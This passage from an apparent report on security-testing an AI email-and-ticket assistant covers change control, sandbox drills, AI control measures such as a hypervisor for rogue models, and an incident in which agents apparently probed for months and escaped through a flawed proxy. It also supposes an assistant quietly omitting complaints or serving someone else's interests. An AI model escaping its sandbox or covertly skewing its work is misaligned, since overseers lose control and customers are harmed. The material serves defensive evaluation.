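The tester should try the old passwords, since replacing a password in the secrets store doesn't always stop an intruder's copy from working. The tester should also check the clean copy of the system for the weakness that let the intruder in. At least one drill should take place at night or during a holiday, because the slowest response matters most. The TechRadar article argues for automatic shutdown because nothing else is fast enough. That is reasonable for the code sandbox, which the company can restart with little disruption, but an attacker who learned how to trigger the shutdown could use it to keep the assistant offline.

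### Changes made after the test

A test result describes the system on the day of the test. The payment card industry requires companies to repeat segmentation tests after any change, but an AI system can change without its owner noticing. For instance, a supplier may update the model without changing its name, or a tool's author may rewrite the description that the model reads.

NIST's outline includes controls for recording the approved configuration, analysing the effect of each change and testing changes in a separate environment. The taxonomy suggests running its probe automatically whenever developers rebuild the software. Thiergart and colleagues add that the developer should record which version of a screening program examined each piece of data, so that staff can screen the data again when a much better version becomes available. The owner of the example system could do the same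 for customers' emails already in the document index.

To test such controls, a tester makes a small unapproved change to a copy of the system, such as adding a word to a tool description or an address to an allowlist. The owner's process should detect the change and either block it or repeat the relevant tests. The tester then makes an unapproved change to the model. If the supplier doesn't let the owner pin or identify the exact model version, the owner can't know whether earlier red-teaming results still apply and should repeat a sample of the attacks every week or so.

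### Should a security test consider the model's aims?

People who design sandboxes tend to leave the model's aims out of a security evaluation. The taxonomy treats prompt injection, mistakes and bad intentions as different causes of the same harmful action, and covers only whether the sandbox would stop that action. According to georgebuilds, sandboxing and alignment (making models want the right things) are "completely separate problems", and an owner needs both.

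James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali go further and assume that an advanced model could go rogue. Their proposed hypervisor, Guillotine, would cut the model off from outside networks, enforce the limits in hardware and include fail-safes like those of a nuclear power plant. This description comes from the Berkman Klein Center (2025), a Harvard research centre that Mickens directs.

A tester who assumes that the model will try anything doesn't have to work out its aims. Evidence about those aims can be unreliable, because what a model writes about its situation may not match what it does, and its behavior can change with the instructions it is given.

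A system can do harm without crossing a boundary, which is an objection to the taxonomy's claim that a perfectly sandboxed agent with bad aims "is still contained". The example assistant is useful only because it can send emails and change tickets. It could leave an urgent complaint out of a summary, or give a customer advice that suits somebody else, without any sandbox failing. The taxonomy partly acknowledges this. It includes a warning that strong isolation doesn't protect remote services, and a layer for governing actions, though it describes that layer as generally possible to bypass.

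The SL5 Standard (Thiergart et al.) treats a misaligned model as a kind of insider but leaves measures specific to it for a later version. For human insiders, it requires background checks, interviews and continuous monitoring in addition to locks and approvals, because someone with legitimate access can do damage that locks don't prevent. The same reasoning applies to a model that has permission to act.

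Green's essay takes up this dispute, and he describes his role as mostly refereeing other people's arguments. The events he recounts partly support each side. OpenAI's agents got out through a flawed proxy and staff responded late, so the TechRadar article can reasonably argue that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome. But according to Green, the agents had also been probing for a way out since about April, and agents that never looked for one would not have used those flaws.

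The two sides disagree less about what owners should do than about what belongs in a security report. A sensible dividing line is whether the forbidden outcome can be written as a rule that a program can check. For a rule such as "Never email one customer text from another customer's ticket", the evaluator can treat the model as hostile and test the controls around it. When a program can't check the requirement, as with "Never leave out a complaint that matters", the owner has to measure how the model behaves on realistic tasks. Those measurements belong in the same report if the system's permissions allow it to do serious harm. The evaluator should present them separately and identify the version of the model and its instructions, because a new version can make the measurements useless.

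### Stating what the evaluation left out

An evaluator can add a short statement like this one to every report. The right-hand column shows possible entries for the example assistant.

| Subject | What the evaluation left out |
|---|---|
| Attackers | Administrators acting dishonestly; attackers with physical access |
| Theft of the model | Attempts to copy the weights through permitted connections |
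| Suppliers | Changes made to the model or libraries before the supplier signed them |
| Hardware | Leaks between programs on the same processor |
| Policy | Whether the gateway's rules are right; the testers checked only that it enforces them |
| Conduct | Unrequested actions during ordinary work |
| Human approval | How often staff approve harmful requests; a script approved everything |
| Response | Time to notice, stop and recover from an intrusion |
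| Later changes | Any version of the model, tools or rules other than those listed in the report |
| For each omission | Who accepted the risk, and when they will reconsider it |
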